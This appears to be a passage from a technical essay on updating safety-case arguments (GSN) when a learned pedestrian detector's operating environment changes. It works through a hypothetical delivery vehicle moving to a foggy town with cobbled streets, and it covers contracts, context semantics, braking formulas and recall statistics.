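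They apply this to an invented aircraft braking system whose computer has two channels, so that one can take over from the other. The probability that a fault in the computer causes a loss of braking commands must stay below 33 in a million per flight. The current estimate is 1.5 in a million. Some of their results, also in millionths, are:

| Failure | Current probability | Highest tolerable probability |
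|---|---|---|
| The monitor wrongly reports a fault | 0.8 | 32.3 |
| The switch between the channels sticks halfway | 0.65 | 32.2 |
| The electronics of one channel fail | 150 | about 145,000 |
| The power supply of one channel fails | 67.5 | about 145,000 |

The first two failures cause a loss of braking commands on their own, so they can become only about 40 or 50 times more likely. A failure in one channel matters only if something else fails too, so the failure of one power supply can become about 2,000 times more likely.

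Jaradat and colleagues record each limit in a "safety contract", which they attach to the relevant claim in the GSN argument. The contract guarantees that the system will meet its target, assuming that only the named component gets worse, that it stays within its limit, that its failures remain independent of all others, and that the logic of the fault tree doesn't change.

The assumption that only one component gets worse is important. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases* (Jaradat and Bate, 2017) considers replacing the power supplies in both channels with a less reliable model. The paper uses a later version of the method, which divides the system's spare margin among all the components in advance.

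- If each new supply has a failure probability of 300 in a million, the figure for the system rises only to about 1.65 in a million. Each channel's own contract still holds, so the argument keeps its structure, though somebody has to replace the description of the old supply.
- At 5,000 in a million, the channels exceed their limits, but the contract for a simultaneous failure of both channels still holds. The system's figure is 28.1.
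- At 6,000 in a million, the system's figure is 39.4, which is over the limit of 33. No contract can contain the change, and the design needs major work.

One supply's failure probability could rise to 145,000 in a million without breaking the requirement if everything else stayed the same, but two supplies at 6,000 in a million each would break it. A change of environment is more like replacing both supplies, because cold or damp can affect many components at once, and their failures may no longer be independent.

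Hardware suits this method because a manufacturer can usually supply a failure probability for a new part, and the fault tree already shows how to turn it into a figure for the whole system. Engineers only need to check whether the new number is within the limit, without predicting what will change. The method is harder to apply to software because, as Fenelon and colleagues warned, software reliability figures may no longer hold under a new mix of demands. Jaradat and colleagues also expect software changes to be harder to predict and contain.

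The company could treat a detector's miss rate as a failure probability and calculate how high it can go before G4 fails, but nobody can know the rate for fog in town B without testing there. Misses are also unlikely to be independent, because fog that hides a pedestrian in one frame will probably hide the same pedestrian in the next.

### The position up to 2020

These methods are among the more developed of their kind. Cârlan and colleagues reviewed 26 approaches from 65 papers. Fifteen could find only the elements that a change affects directly, so an engineer had to work out the effects on the rest of the argument. Eight also traced those further effects, and the other three regenerated parts of the argument from templates instead of tracing the effects.

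Most of the approaches produced false alarms, and the rest were limited to particular kinds of change or system. Only two included any quantitative assessment. One was the sensitivity analysis above, which the reviewers regard as usable only for hardware. The other was a proposal to calculate how a change affects confidence in the argument, but it included no details of the calculation. The review defines accuracy as freedom from false alarms, so it doesn't establish how often any of the 26 approaches misses a lapsed claim.

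Cârlan and colleagues knew of no approach that dealt with a changed contextual assumption, and this is the gap that matters most for town B. An engineer who faced such a change had to check by hand the entire argument that depended on the assumption. Cârlan and colleagues credit one research platform, AMASS, with some support for updating a component's contracts when such an assumption changes. This helps with the repair but doesn't show which claims need repairing.

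### Work since 2020

Software can now trace the effects of a failed assumption through an argument. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the current GSN standard into a form that a computer can search and reason about, with 58 logical rules. Engineers can search for the claims that an objection affects, for example, or for evidence more than 180 days old. If someone marks an assumption as invalid, the rules mark every element in its context as invalid too.

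This saves the engineer from following the arrows by hand, but it makes the result no more precise. OntoGSN doesn't check what the statements in the argument mean, so it cannot distinguish a claim that needs the assumption from one that merely falls within its scope. Another rule, at least in the simplified form that Momcilovic and colleagues give, makes every element in an assumption's context "not true" if the assumption is not true. If the company records that A1, the assumption that the test data resemble operation, is false in town B, this rule would make G4 false, although G4 has only lapsed.

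In 2022, researchers also proposed two methods specifically for learned components. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a more general framework for keeping an argument current from design through operation and later modification. After a change, an impact analysis would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and "uncertain" would suit G4 well. Each claim would also carry an estimate of the cost of renewing its evidence, an idea taken from an earlier method called ReASSURE. Engineers could then decide what to redo first by weighing that cost against the claim's importance for safety.

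Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the design stage, which they demonstrate on a model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. When an engineer edits the list of properties that the robot must satisfy, their software runs a model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a mathematical model, and then regenerates the part of the argument that rests on the results. This works because the model already contains the probabilities that the robot will meet high radiation or stray into a forbidden zone, so the software can recalculate the consequences whenever those figures change. They leave automated impact analysis and learned components to future work.

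## How a new operating environment enters the argument

Cârlan and colleagues note that UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to revisit the safety case when the intended environment changes. Doing so is difficult partly because safety engineers have not agreed on what it means to include an environment in a GSN argument.

### What a context commits its author to

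In the delivery vehicle's argument, the operating domain appears once, as context C1 on the top goal. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, pointed out that readers can take such an element in several ways. Applied to C1, they are:

- an assertion, that the vehicle really does operate in the conditions C1 describes;
- a definition, that these are the conditions G1 is about;
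- a pointer to a document where the reader can find details of the conditions.

If C1 is an assertion, the first foggy dawn in town B makes it false, and every claim that relied on it loses a premise. If C1 is a definition, the fog can't make it false, so the old argument is still good for town A, but the company needs a new one for town B. If C1 is a pointer to a document, Graydon calls its effect indeterminate, because a reader could look up anything in that document. Graydon also mentions another possibility, which came up in discussion with Tim Kelly, whose doctoral thesis was one of the first specifications of GSN. On this view, the claims lower down inherit the understanding that the context has created, rather than the contextual information itself.

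The current GSN standard doesn't settle whether a context is a definition or an assertion. The SCSC working group writes that contexts "define or constrain the scope over which the claim is made", which sounds like a definition, but it also describes a contextual statement as making an assertion that nothing lower in the argument should undermine. In its guidance, the group warns authors not to use a context for information meant to support a claim. In one of its examples of misuse, a context states that a system has no common-mode failures (single causes that disable several parts at once), when this should have been an assumption.

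The group also expects authors to use assumptions for whatever a strategy takes for granted about the operating environment. A company that doesn't want to deal with ice could therefore write "the operating domain excludes icy streets" as a context, or "the streets are never icy" as an assumption. If a street ices over, the assumption becomes false but the context remains true.

The standard's running example is a factory press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within a particular plant, and one of its contexts names the plant. Some of the claims underneath concern hazards, such as hands trapped in the drive machinery, and others concern compliance with British regulations. If the owner shipped the press to a plant abroad, the claims about British regulations would no longer be relevant, but the claim that a cage surrounds the drive belts would still hold. Both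 kinds of claim inherit the plant as context, so the diagram doesn't help an engineer tell which ones the move affects.

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues took a stricter view of context. They proposed pairing each safety argument with a second argument about why the first deserves confidence, in which the writer has to defend every context. In their insulin pump example, one context is the pump's design documentation. The defence of that context addresses the possibility that somebody used the wrong version of the document or that a patient has altered the pump.

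In Graydon's analysis, attaching a context in this kind of argument amounts to claiming that the item is the kind of thing its name suggests and that it has every property the argument beneath it needs. For C1, the second claim would mean that the description of town A includes everything G2 to G6 depend on. The company could check that only by finding all those dependencies, so the single arrow to C1 would amount to a claim that P1 is true.

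Graydon was also an author of the 2011 proposal, but came to think it dangerous for people to use GSN with both views in mind. In Graydon's hypothetical case, a reviewer thinks the operating context only limits the situations the argument covers, and so doesn't check it. Someone else reads a statement in the same document about how the system will be used and assumes the review has confirmed it, when nobody has checked it. The same could happen with the delivery vehicle. The regulator's reviewer might accept the argument as one about the conditions in C1, while the company's managers take the approval to mean that somebody has compared C1 with the actual streets.

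### Context as a definition only

Graydon's remedy was to use contexts only to explain terms. A context must have the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase and Y is its meaning. Readers should judge the argument as if Y replaced X everywhere in the context's scope. An author may not give a phrase two meanings in the same place or define it in terms of itself.

A context of this kind is neither true nor false, so any claim that could be false has to go elsewhere in the argument. In Graydon's reworked insulin pump argument, "routine use" means use according to the user's guide to treat a listed set of conditions. The original argument had also implied, by attaching a list of hazards, that the list was complete. Graydon made the list's completeness a separate goal, which needs evidence. Graydon could also have used a justification, but thought elements that affect a whole area of the argument complicate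 change management and review.

The Object Management Group, a consortium that publishes standards for software modelling, has adopted much of this in *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.4*, a draft of its common format for assurance cases. The definition is in an informative chapter, so tools don't have to follow it. The draft also allows a context to contain no explanation if it refers to another element, so a context can still be only a pointer. Wheeler's *ArgumentReasoning Connection to AssertedInference is Underspecified in SACM v2.3* explains that in version 2.3, the formal version from October 2023, a context can be either a document or a claim. A claim can be false, so the formal version still permits what Graydon wanted to rule out.

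Under Graydon's rule, if the company adds fog at dawn to the definition of the delivery vehicle's "operating domain", only the claims that mention the domain change. These are currently G1 ("the detector is safe enough in the operating domain") and G3 ("the data cover the domain"). G4 is the claim that recall meets the requirement, so it would have to be reworded as "recall meets the requirement in the operating domain" before the new definition could affect it. Graydon accepts that authors may have to reword claims in this way for the sake of clarity.

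So somebody has to decide which claims need those extra words. G4 and G6 clearly do, since the detector and the monitor both have to work in whatever weather the vehicle meets. G5, about the installed file and the delay, doesn't. G2, the claim that the required recall is the right one, can easily seem like a calculation that has nothing to do with the weather.

### The move to town B

Suppose that, besides fog, town B has many cobbled streets, where the tyres grip less well, and that the vehicle meets three times as many pedestrians there as in town A. The hazard analysis behind G2 uses a stopping distance that engineers measured on town A's asphalt and a count of town A's pedestrians, but it doesn't label either figure as specific to that town. The company's description of the change, "add fog at dawn", mentions neither the cobbles nor the extra pedestrians.

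The move undermines every claim except G5. The coverage report for G3 lists no foggy images, nobody has measured recall in fog for G4, and nobody has tested the monitor in fog for G6. G2 lapses because of the cobbles and the extra pedestrians, and G1 lapses because it depends on the others. G5 keeps its support because the installed file is still the one that was tested and this detector does the same amount of work on every image.

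When C1 is attached to the top goal, the propagation rules mark the whole argument. If the company instead attaches the domain only to G3, G4 and G6, the rules mark those three branches and then G1 above them.

| Claim | Actual effect of the move | Domain attached to G1 | Domain attached to G3, G4 and G6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1: safe enough | Lapses | Marked | Marked |
| G2: right requirement | Lapses | Marked | Missed |
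| G3: data cover the domain | Lapses | Marked | Marked |
| G4: recall | Lapses | Marked | Marked |
| G5: installed model and delay | Keeps its support | False alarm | Not marked |
| G6: monitor | Lapses | Marked | Marked |

The company might spend a day repeating checks because of the false alarm at G5. Missing G2 is much more serious. Suppose the hazard analysis allows the detector to miss one pedestrian in every 100,000 encounters. Town A has 10,000 encounters a year, so this limit allows one miss every ten years. Town B has 30,000, so the same limit allows a miss about every three years and four months. To keep to one miss every ten years, the company would need a limit of one in 300,000. If it doesn't notice that the limit must change, it could spend months collecting foggy images and retesting the detector, and then pass G4 against a requirement that is three times too lenient.

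Attaching C1 to the top goal gives the engineer a chance to notice this but doesn't guarantee it. G2 is on the list with everything else, and the engineer still has to decide whether the change affects it. An engineer who is thinking of "fog at dawn" will open the hazard analysis, find nothing about visibility, and reasonably clear G2, recording that the analysis doesn't depend on fog. That might be true, but other things have changed besides the fog.

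The SCSC working group's rule that nothing in the argument should contradict its context has a similar weakness. Once C1 includes fog, the coverage report plainly contradicts it, because the report counts no foggy images. The hazard analysis doesn't contradict anything, because it omits the conditions that were assumed when it was written.

The company could improve on both placements in the table by replacing C1 with separate contexts for weather, light, road surface and pedestrian traffic, each attached only to the claims it affects. Weather would go to G3, G4 and G6, and road surface to G2. Adding fog would then leave G5 unaffected, and a change from asphalt to cobbles would lead directly to the hazard analysis. But leaving out an arrow means judging that a condition doesn't matter to a claim. Ten conditions and five claims would require fifty such judgements, and the diagram wouldn't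 show which of them were wrong.

All these versions also treat a mark as all or nothing, although fog may weaken one claim far more than another. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe that GSN typically has no rules for working out how much confidence an argument justifies. They turn to Subjective Logic, a way of calculating with opinions divided into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This division would suit a lapsed claim. When the company adds fog, some of its belief in G4 should become uncertainty, but its disbelief should not change until somebody tests the detector in fog.

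### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The company can satisfy P2 for the fog by editing C1, a recorded item, but it can't do so for the cobbles, because no element of the argument mentions grip. "The vehicle is going to town B" contradicts a figure in the hazard analysis only if somebody knows that the figure came from town A. A new environment differs from the old one in many ways, and the company can trace only the differences that it has noticed and can connect to something in the record.

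An assumption about the operating environment can enter the hazard analysis without anyone being careless. The SCSC working group advises that a safety case doesn't have to define every term, because readers can be relied on to understand commonplace ones. This is sensible, because an argument that defined "road" and "pedestrian" in full would be unreadable. But when the company and the regulator both know town A, they take "road" to mean a road like the ones there. Nobody notices this assumption until the vehicle goes somewhere with different roads.

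*Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis* proposes improving argument templates to help engineers find and check such assumptions. Cârlan and Gallina (2020) point out that operating contexts will change more often as systems such as connected cars begin to cooperate with new types of partner. A good template could also help with the delivery vehicle. If the template for G2 had included a blank for "road surface on which the stopping distance was measured", whoever wrote the argument would have had to fill it in.

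*Leveraging Change Patterns and Software Traceability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Notre Dame, describes ADRP, a tool that produces a report to help a safety analyst judge whether assumptions about the environment are still valid. The report also recommends what to do about those that aren't. In the dissertation's evaluation, ADRP consistently diagnosed the problematic assumptions. This is encouraging for assumptions that somebody has already identified. The assumption about grip in G2 is harder to check because it is implicit in the stopping distance, and an analyst would first have to notice it.

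### Evidence that software can query

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng et al., 2022) proposes a method for learned components whose environment keeps changing. Engineers attach tags to the argument and turn each piece of evidence into a measured quantity or a logical formula. When the environment changes, they run a query over the argument, and software highlights the evidence that is no longer valid. The paper's example is a driverless factory vehicle whose emergency braking system detects obstacles with a camera and may have to work on a different shop floor.

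Tags could remove the false alarm at G5. If the company tagged Sn3, the test results, with "weather", and tagged Sn4 only with "installed file" and "computer", a query about weather would return Sn3 but not Sn4. Tagging has the same effect as attaching separate contexts to separate claims, but it applies to individual pieces of evidence.

Turning evidence into a formula adds something that tags don't. Cheng and colleagues use a formula for braking distance, and the standard one from physics shows the advantage. On a level road, a vehicle that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops within

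*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*μg*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, *μ* is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance the vehicle covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

Suppose the delivery vehicle travels at 5 m/s (18 km/h), the delay is half a second, and the hazard analysis requires the detector to find pedestrians from 8 metres away. The evidence is then the formula *d* ≤ 8 metres, which software can check. On wet asphalt in town A, with *μ* = 0.5, the vehicle stops in 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.0 metres, so the evidence is valid. On slippery cobbles in town B, with *μ* = 0.2, it needs 2.5 + 6.4 = 8.9 metres, so the evidence is invalid.

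In a prose hazard analysis, an analyst could write "stopping distance: 5 metres" without considering the road. The formula requires a value for grip, *μ*, which then becomes a recorded item that a change can challenge. That would repair one of the two omissions in G2.

The company can also use the formula to choose a response. At 4 m/s the vehicle would stop on the cobbles in about 6.1 metres, so lowering the speed limit to 4 m/s would make this piece of evidence valid again without new images. If that made deliveries too slow, the company could require the detector to find pedestrians from 9 metres away, but it would then have to test the detector at that distance and might have to retrain it.

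However, a formula covers only the conditions that appear in it, and the one above assumes a level road. On a street that falls by 1 metre in every 10, gravity cancels about half of the braking force that cobbles with *μ* = 0.2 can provide, so a vehicle travelling at 4 m/s needs about 10.2 metres to stop. If the company has not recorded the slope, the software will still calculate 6.1 metres and report that the evidence is valid. An engineer might trust that answer more than a vague sentence in a prose analysis because it comes from a calculation.

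Such a formula is also harder to write for the detector than for the brakes. Apart from small corrections, physicists know which quantities determine a stopping distance and how to combine them, but nobody has an equation that gives a particular detector's recall from the density of fog. The method therefore has to treat recall as a measured quantity, and somebody has to measure it for each new environment.

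Cheng and colleagues have tried their method only as a prototype and have not measured how much invalid evidence the queries find or miss. They also acknowledge that their example argument has gaps. The method is a plausible way to organise a safety case, but it is not yet clear how well it would perform on a large one.

### From the input space to the data and the requirements

*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents the other 2022 method, which is specifically for arguments that the data used to develop a learned component are sufficient. In the delivery vehicle's case, that is mainly G3. The method starts from the component's input space, which is the range of inputs it might receive. When that range changes, the method analyses the effects on other products of the safety work, such as data sets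 and performance requirements, and recommends to the engineers how to deal with them. The analysis is semi-automated, partly qualitative and partly quantitative.

The change for town B would add foggy scenes to the input space. A qualitative question is which data sets were supposed to cover the whole space, and a quantitative one is how many foggy images those data sets contain. They contain none, so an obvious recommendation is to collect some.

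The link to performance requirements is particularly useful because the company left it out when it attached the domain only to G3, G4 and G6. If fog hides pedestrians from the camera until they are 12 metres away instead of 30, the detector has fewer video frames in which to find them before the vehicle must brake. A limit on misses that was strict enough in clear weather may then be too lenient. An engineer who traces the change in the input space to the requirement has a reason to reopen G2, even though its wording does not refer to the weather. To do this, the engineer needs a record of how the requirement was derived from the driving situation. Gauerhof and colleagues showed how to keep such a record in their earlier work on pedestrian crossings, where they traced safety requirements through the stages of development.

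Some features of an environment don't appear in a detector's input. The camera may show that a street is cobbled, but it doesn't measure grip, so a safe surface and a slippery one could produce the same image. An increase in pedestrians may not add any new kind of image, since town A has pedestrians too, but it means the detector has to find them more often. An engineer who listed only the new kinds of scene in town B would miss both reasons why G2 has lapsed.

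Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues built their method into FASTEN, an environment for model-based safety engineering, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for an automated driving system. They aim to identify the effects of a change accurately, which would improve considerably on the many earlier methods that produce false alarms. This demonstration shows that engineers can carry out the steps. To measure how often the method misses an affected claim, researchers would have to compare its results with an independent list of the claims that had actually lapsed, preferably after a real move to a new environment.

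Both methods also need somebody to name the relevant condition. Suppose the stallholders at town B's dawn market wear long white coats, which are hard to see in fog. If the company has no tag for clothing and doesn't use clothing to describe the input space, nobody will enter white coats as a change. A query about fog will return the test results, and the company will collect foggy images. If it collects them on days without a market, the coverage report will show that fog is now covered and the new test results will support G4, but the detector may still miss the stallholders.

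## What a test result shows, and for which conditions

Tracing misses the stallholders' white coats because nobody recorded clothing as a condition. Suppose instead that the company has recorded every condition that matters and fully described the move to town B. Tracing then leads to G4, the claim that recall meets the requirement, and to Sn3, the test results that support it. How much of that support the company can keep depends on P3, the premise that a claim keeps its support until something challenges its recorded dependencies. P3 was reasonable for the reactor trip system's timing tests, but a recall figure is an estimate, so its value as evidence depends on what it estimates.

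### Sampling error

Suppose the detector finds 650 of the 1,000 pedestrians in town A's test images, a recall of 0.65. The company wants to know *r*, the detector's recall over all the pedestrians it could meet in town A. If the 1,000 are a random sample of those, the number found, *K*, follows the binomial distribution:

P(*K* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) *r*^*k* (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here *n* is the number of pedestrians in the test and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of them. The standard error of the measured recall is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), or about 0.015. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.62 to 0.68. If the company repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain *r*.

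The pedestrians can vary in how easy they are to find, because a random sample includes easy and hard ones roughly in proportion to their numbers, and *r* is the average over them. But the results must be independent, which they aren't if ten of the pedestrians appear in the same blurred image. The sample must also come from the population the claim is about.

The interval covers only sampling error, the chance that the test happened to include unusually many easy or hard pedestrians. With 100,000 pedestrians instead of 1,000, it would shrink from 0.03 each way to 0.003. But if all of them came from town A, none would be in fog, and the company would learn nothing more about town B. If recall in town B is really 0.59, both tests' intervals miss it, but the larger test's interval, 0.647 to 0.653, looks much more certain.

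Safety standards have long stated this condition. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the assumptions behind statistical testing in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The first is that the test data have the same distribution as the demands (events that require the system to act) in operation. For example, engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station tested its protection computer on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. They could list the relevant events in advance, but nobody can list all the events that a perception system might need to handle on a street.

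Researchers who evaluate language models now draw a similar distinction. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider confidence interval because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Even that interval applies only to questions similar to those in the test.

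Somebody therefore has to add the remaining doubt to a safety argument by hand. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) includes a GSN claim about a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Based on those counts alone, the uncertainty is only 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then add more because they may not know enough about the quality of the data set, but they can't work out how much to add from the counts.

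### Recall as a weighted sum

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes two hypothetical testers who check the same image classifier, which recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both have measured correctly, but neither figure is right for Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about four cats to three dogs. Weighting the recognition rates for cats and dogs by that ratio gives 90.7%.

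For the same reason, Wiesbrock objects to treating combinatorial tests, which cover combinations of conditions efficiently, as statistical evidence. SMIRK's 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians were a combinatorial test, so its success in 23 of them doesn't mean it would avoid 92% of collisions in use.

The same weighting works for recall. If *w*ᵢ is the share of pedestrians whom the vehicle meets in situation *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the detector's recall in that situation, then

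*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*r*ₘ

This sum is exact if every pedestrian belongs to exactly one situation. Reliability engineers call the list of shares an operational profile and use the same sum for other systems. Bishop and Povyakalo apply it to failures per demand. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the profile with evidence of a classifier's robustness to small changes in its input, and provide templates for the resulting safety argument. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, applies the sum to accidents per mile and objects to summarising a vehicle's test drives in a single accident rate, because that treats every mile as equally risky. If the test miles were easier than the miles to come, a prediction based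 on that single rate will be too optimistic.

A change in the profile can matter a great deal when a situation was rare in testing. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the mix in operation matches the mix in the tests, the engineers can be 95% confident that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. If the rarest class then grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000, although the system has not changed and has never failed. The bound rises this much because six passes are weak evidence. A system that failed 39% of the time in that class would still have about a 5% chance of passing all six tests, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%, or 40 in 1,000. If the engineers had run 300 more tests in that class beforehand, and any one class had grown by ten percentage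 points, the bound would have risen only to about 2.2 in 1,000.

The formula also gives the company a way to split G4. If the vehicle meets pedestrians on clear days, on rainy nights and in fog at dawn, G4 can rest on four smaller claims:

- G4.DAY: the detector's recall on clear days.
- G4.RAIN: its recall on rainy nights.
- G4.FOG: its recall in fog at dawn.
- G4.MIX: the share of pedestrians whom the vehicle meets in each situation.

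The strategy above these goals is to show that the weighted sum reaches the required recall. The move to town B removes the support for G4.MIX, because the old shares describe town A. It also adds G4.FOG, for which the company has no evidence yet. G4.DAY and G4.RAIN can keep their support if recall in those situations doesn't depend on the town. In that case, the company has to count pedestrians in town B and test the detector in fog, but it doesn't have to repeat the whole test. This makes the score more like the brake's fault tree, in which an engineer could replace the figure for one pump and recalculate.

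### CUBICS

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Jessica Kelly and Trapp (2026) built a method on this kind of split and tried it on a real detector. Their contribution is to turn the underlying probability theory, which they don't present as new, into separate contracts that can support a safety case.

Engineers first divide the operating domain by conditions such as weather and time of day, and each combination is a situation. The component's contract then has two parts: assumptions about how likely each situation is, and a guarantee for each situation about how often the component succeeds. Both take the form of opinions in Subjective Logic. If the detector finds *f* pedestrians in a situation and misses *m*, the opinion about its recall there is

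belief = *f* / (*f* + *m* + 2)

disbelief = *m* / (*f* + *m* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*f* + *m* + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 with no data and shrinks as results come in. The expected recall is normally the belief plus half the uncertainty, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary pedestrian found and one missed. The method then combines the opinions for the different situations into an overall opinion, weighting each by the probability of its situation. Engineers can continue to update the opinions with results from operation.

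Herd and colleagues first checked the method on simulated data, with eight situations whose failure rates they had set themselves. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates but remained less certain for situations that had come up rarely.

For the main experiment they trained YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 road images with labels for weather and time of day. According to *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), the images come from the regions around several US cities, such as New York and San Francisco. Herd and colleagues tested the detector on the 10,000 images in the collection's validation set and counted how many of the labelled people it found:

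| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | – | – | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

These recalls are far below SMIRK's, partly because they count every labelled person, however distant. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, used the same validation set with a smaller detector. In the set's daytime city images, 63% of the people were less than 32 pixels tall at that detector's input size. Missing someone that far away may not matter for safety, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their counts give it the same weight as missing someone nearby.

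The pooled figure does not reflect the detector's trouble in fog, because the 22 people in fog make up far less than 1% of the total. The detector could have found all of them or none without noticeably changing the figure. Herd and colleagues suggest that an engineer who sees the separate figures could keep the vehicle out of such conditions or collect more data in them first.

Recombining the situations again gave an overall expected recall of 0.653, because each situation was weighted by its frequency in the data set. Different weights could change that total. The overall uncertainty was 21 times the pooled figure, but still only 0.0017. It applies to recall on images with BDD100K's mix of conditions, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty about recall in another town.

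Herd and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the starting assumptions by replacing the neutral expectation of 0.5 with 0.1 and then 0.9. The estimate for clear days barely changed, while the estimate for fog ranged from 0.217 to 0.283. In one extreme case, the test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Dividing detections by trucks gives a recall of zero. CUBICS gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which shows that almost nothing is known about recall in that condition.

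### Wrongly labelled situations

All of this depends on matching each result to the right conditions. BDD100K's weather labels are sometimes wrong. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows images labeled "rainy" that were taken in clear or cloudy weather, and the researchers selected the images that did show rain by hand.

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Herd and colleagues relabelled up to half of the clear-day results as another situation. When they relabelled them as snowy nights, which already had plenty of data, the estimate for snowy nights rose moderately. For fog at dawn or dusk, even a small share of wrong labels visibly changed the estimate. Both estimates drifted towards the clear-day figure. The researchers conclude that wrong labels mainly reduce the benefit of separating the situations and don't lead to false confidence. They also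 conclude that the ranking of situations by risk stays the same at realistic error rates.

The first part of that conclusion seems too optimistic for fog. If 1% of the clear-day pedestrians were mislabelled as being in fog, they would add 42 people to the 22 already there. Measured recall in fog would rise from 0.23 to about 0.5, roughly twice the correct figure, while the uncertainty given by CUBICS's formula would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. Fog would still rank as the worst of the three situations, but an engineer who compared its measured recall with a threshold could be badly misled.

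The general method also calculates the probability of a situation by multiplying the probabilities of its conditions. This is correct only if the conditions are independent, and in town B they aren't. Suppose the vehicle meets 10% of its pedestrians at dawn and 10% in fog, and fog occurs every dawn and at no other time. The true share for fog at dawn is 10%, but multiplication gives 1%. The company can avoid this error by counting the combinations directly. Alternatively, Wiesbrock has engineers state how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on each other, and software then calculates how common each combination is.

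### The two towns in numbers

Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector had the same results as the one in CUBICS, with the figures for clear days and rainy nights coming from the tests in town A and the figure for fog from a first, small trial in town B. Suppose also that G4 requires an overall recall of 0.63. This threshold is only for illustration and is too low for a real vehicle that has to find pedestrians at close range.

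| Situation | Measured recall | Share of pedestrians, town A | Share of pedestrians, town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.650 | 95% | 70% |
| Rainy night | 0.581 | 5% | 20% |
| Fog at dawn | 0.227 | 0% | 10% |
| **Overall recall** | | **0.647** | **0.594** |

(Recall in fog is 0.227 here, not 0.250, because these are the plain ratios without CUBICS's two imaginary pedestrians.)

The detector passes in town A, where the 95% interval for the total runs from about 0.633 to 0.661, entirely above the threshold. In town B, it falls short of the threshold by 0.036. Fog causes about four fifths of the drop between the towns, and the additional rainy nights cause the rest.

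Rain alone could also make the detector fail. If town B had no fog but the vehicle met 30% of its pedestrians on rainy nights, overall recall would be 0.6295, just below the threshold. The company would already have tested every kind of image involved, and G4.DAY and G4.RAIN would be unchanged. Only the mix of conditions would differ, which is the danger Fenelon and colleagues warned of.

An average can also hide a serious weakness in one situation. If only 1% of pedestrians appeared in fog and the other shares were close to town A's, overall recall would be about 0.642 and G4 would pass, even though the detector missed three quarters of the people in fog. The company may therefore want to set a minimum recall for each situation as well as overall.

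The recall in fog was measured on only 22 pedestrians, and its exact binomial 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.45. Across that interval, with the other two recalls held at their measured values, the total for town B ranges from 0.579 to 0.617. A total of 0.63 would require a recall in fog of at least 0.586, well above the interval. On this calculation, G4 is false in town B, not merely lapsed.

But the calculation treats the 22 pedestrians as independent, and they probably aren't. Becker and colleagues counted the labels in BDD100K and found only one validation image labelled as both foggy and dawn or dusk, so all 22 people in CUBICS's fog result were probably in the same picture. Unusually thick fog or a distant crowd would have affected most of them together. One picture can't show how much recall varies between foggy scenes, so the interval of 0.08 to 0.45 is too narrow by an unknown amount.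 *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) left fog out of its comparison of weather conditions because the validation set has only 13 foggy images in total.

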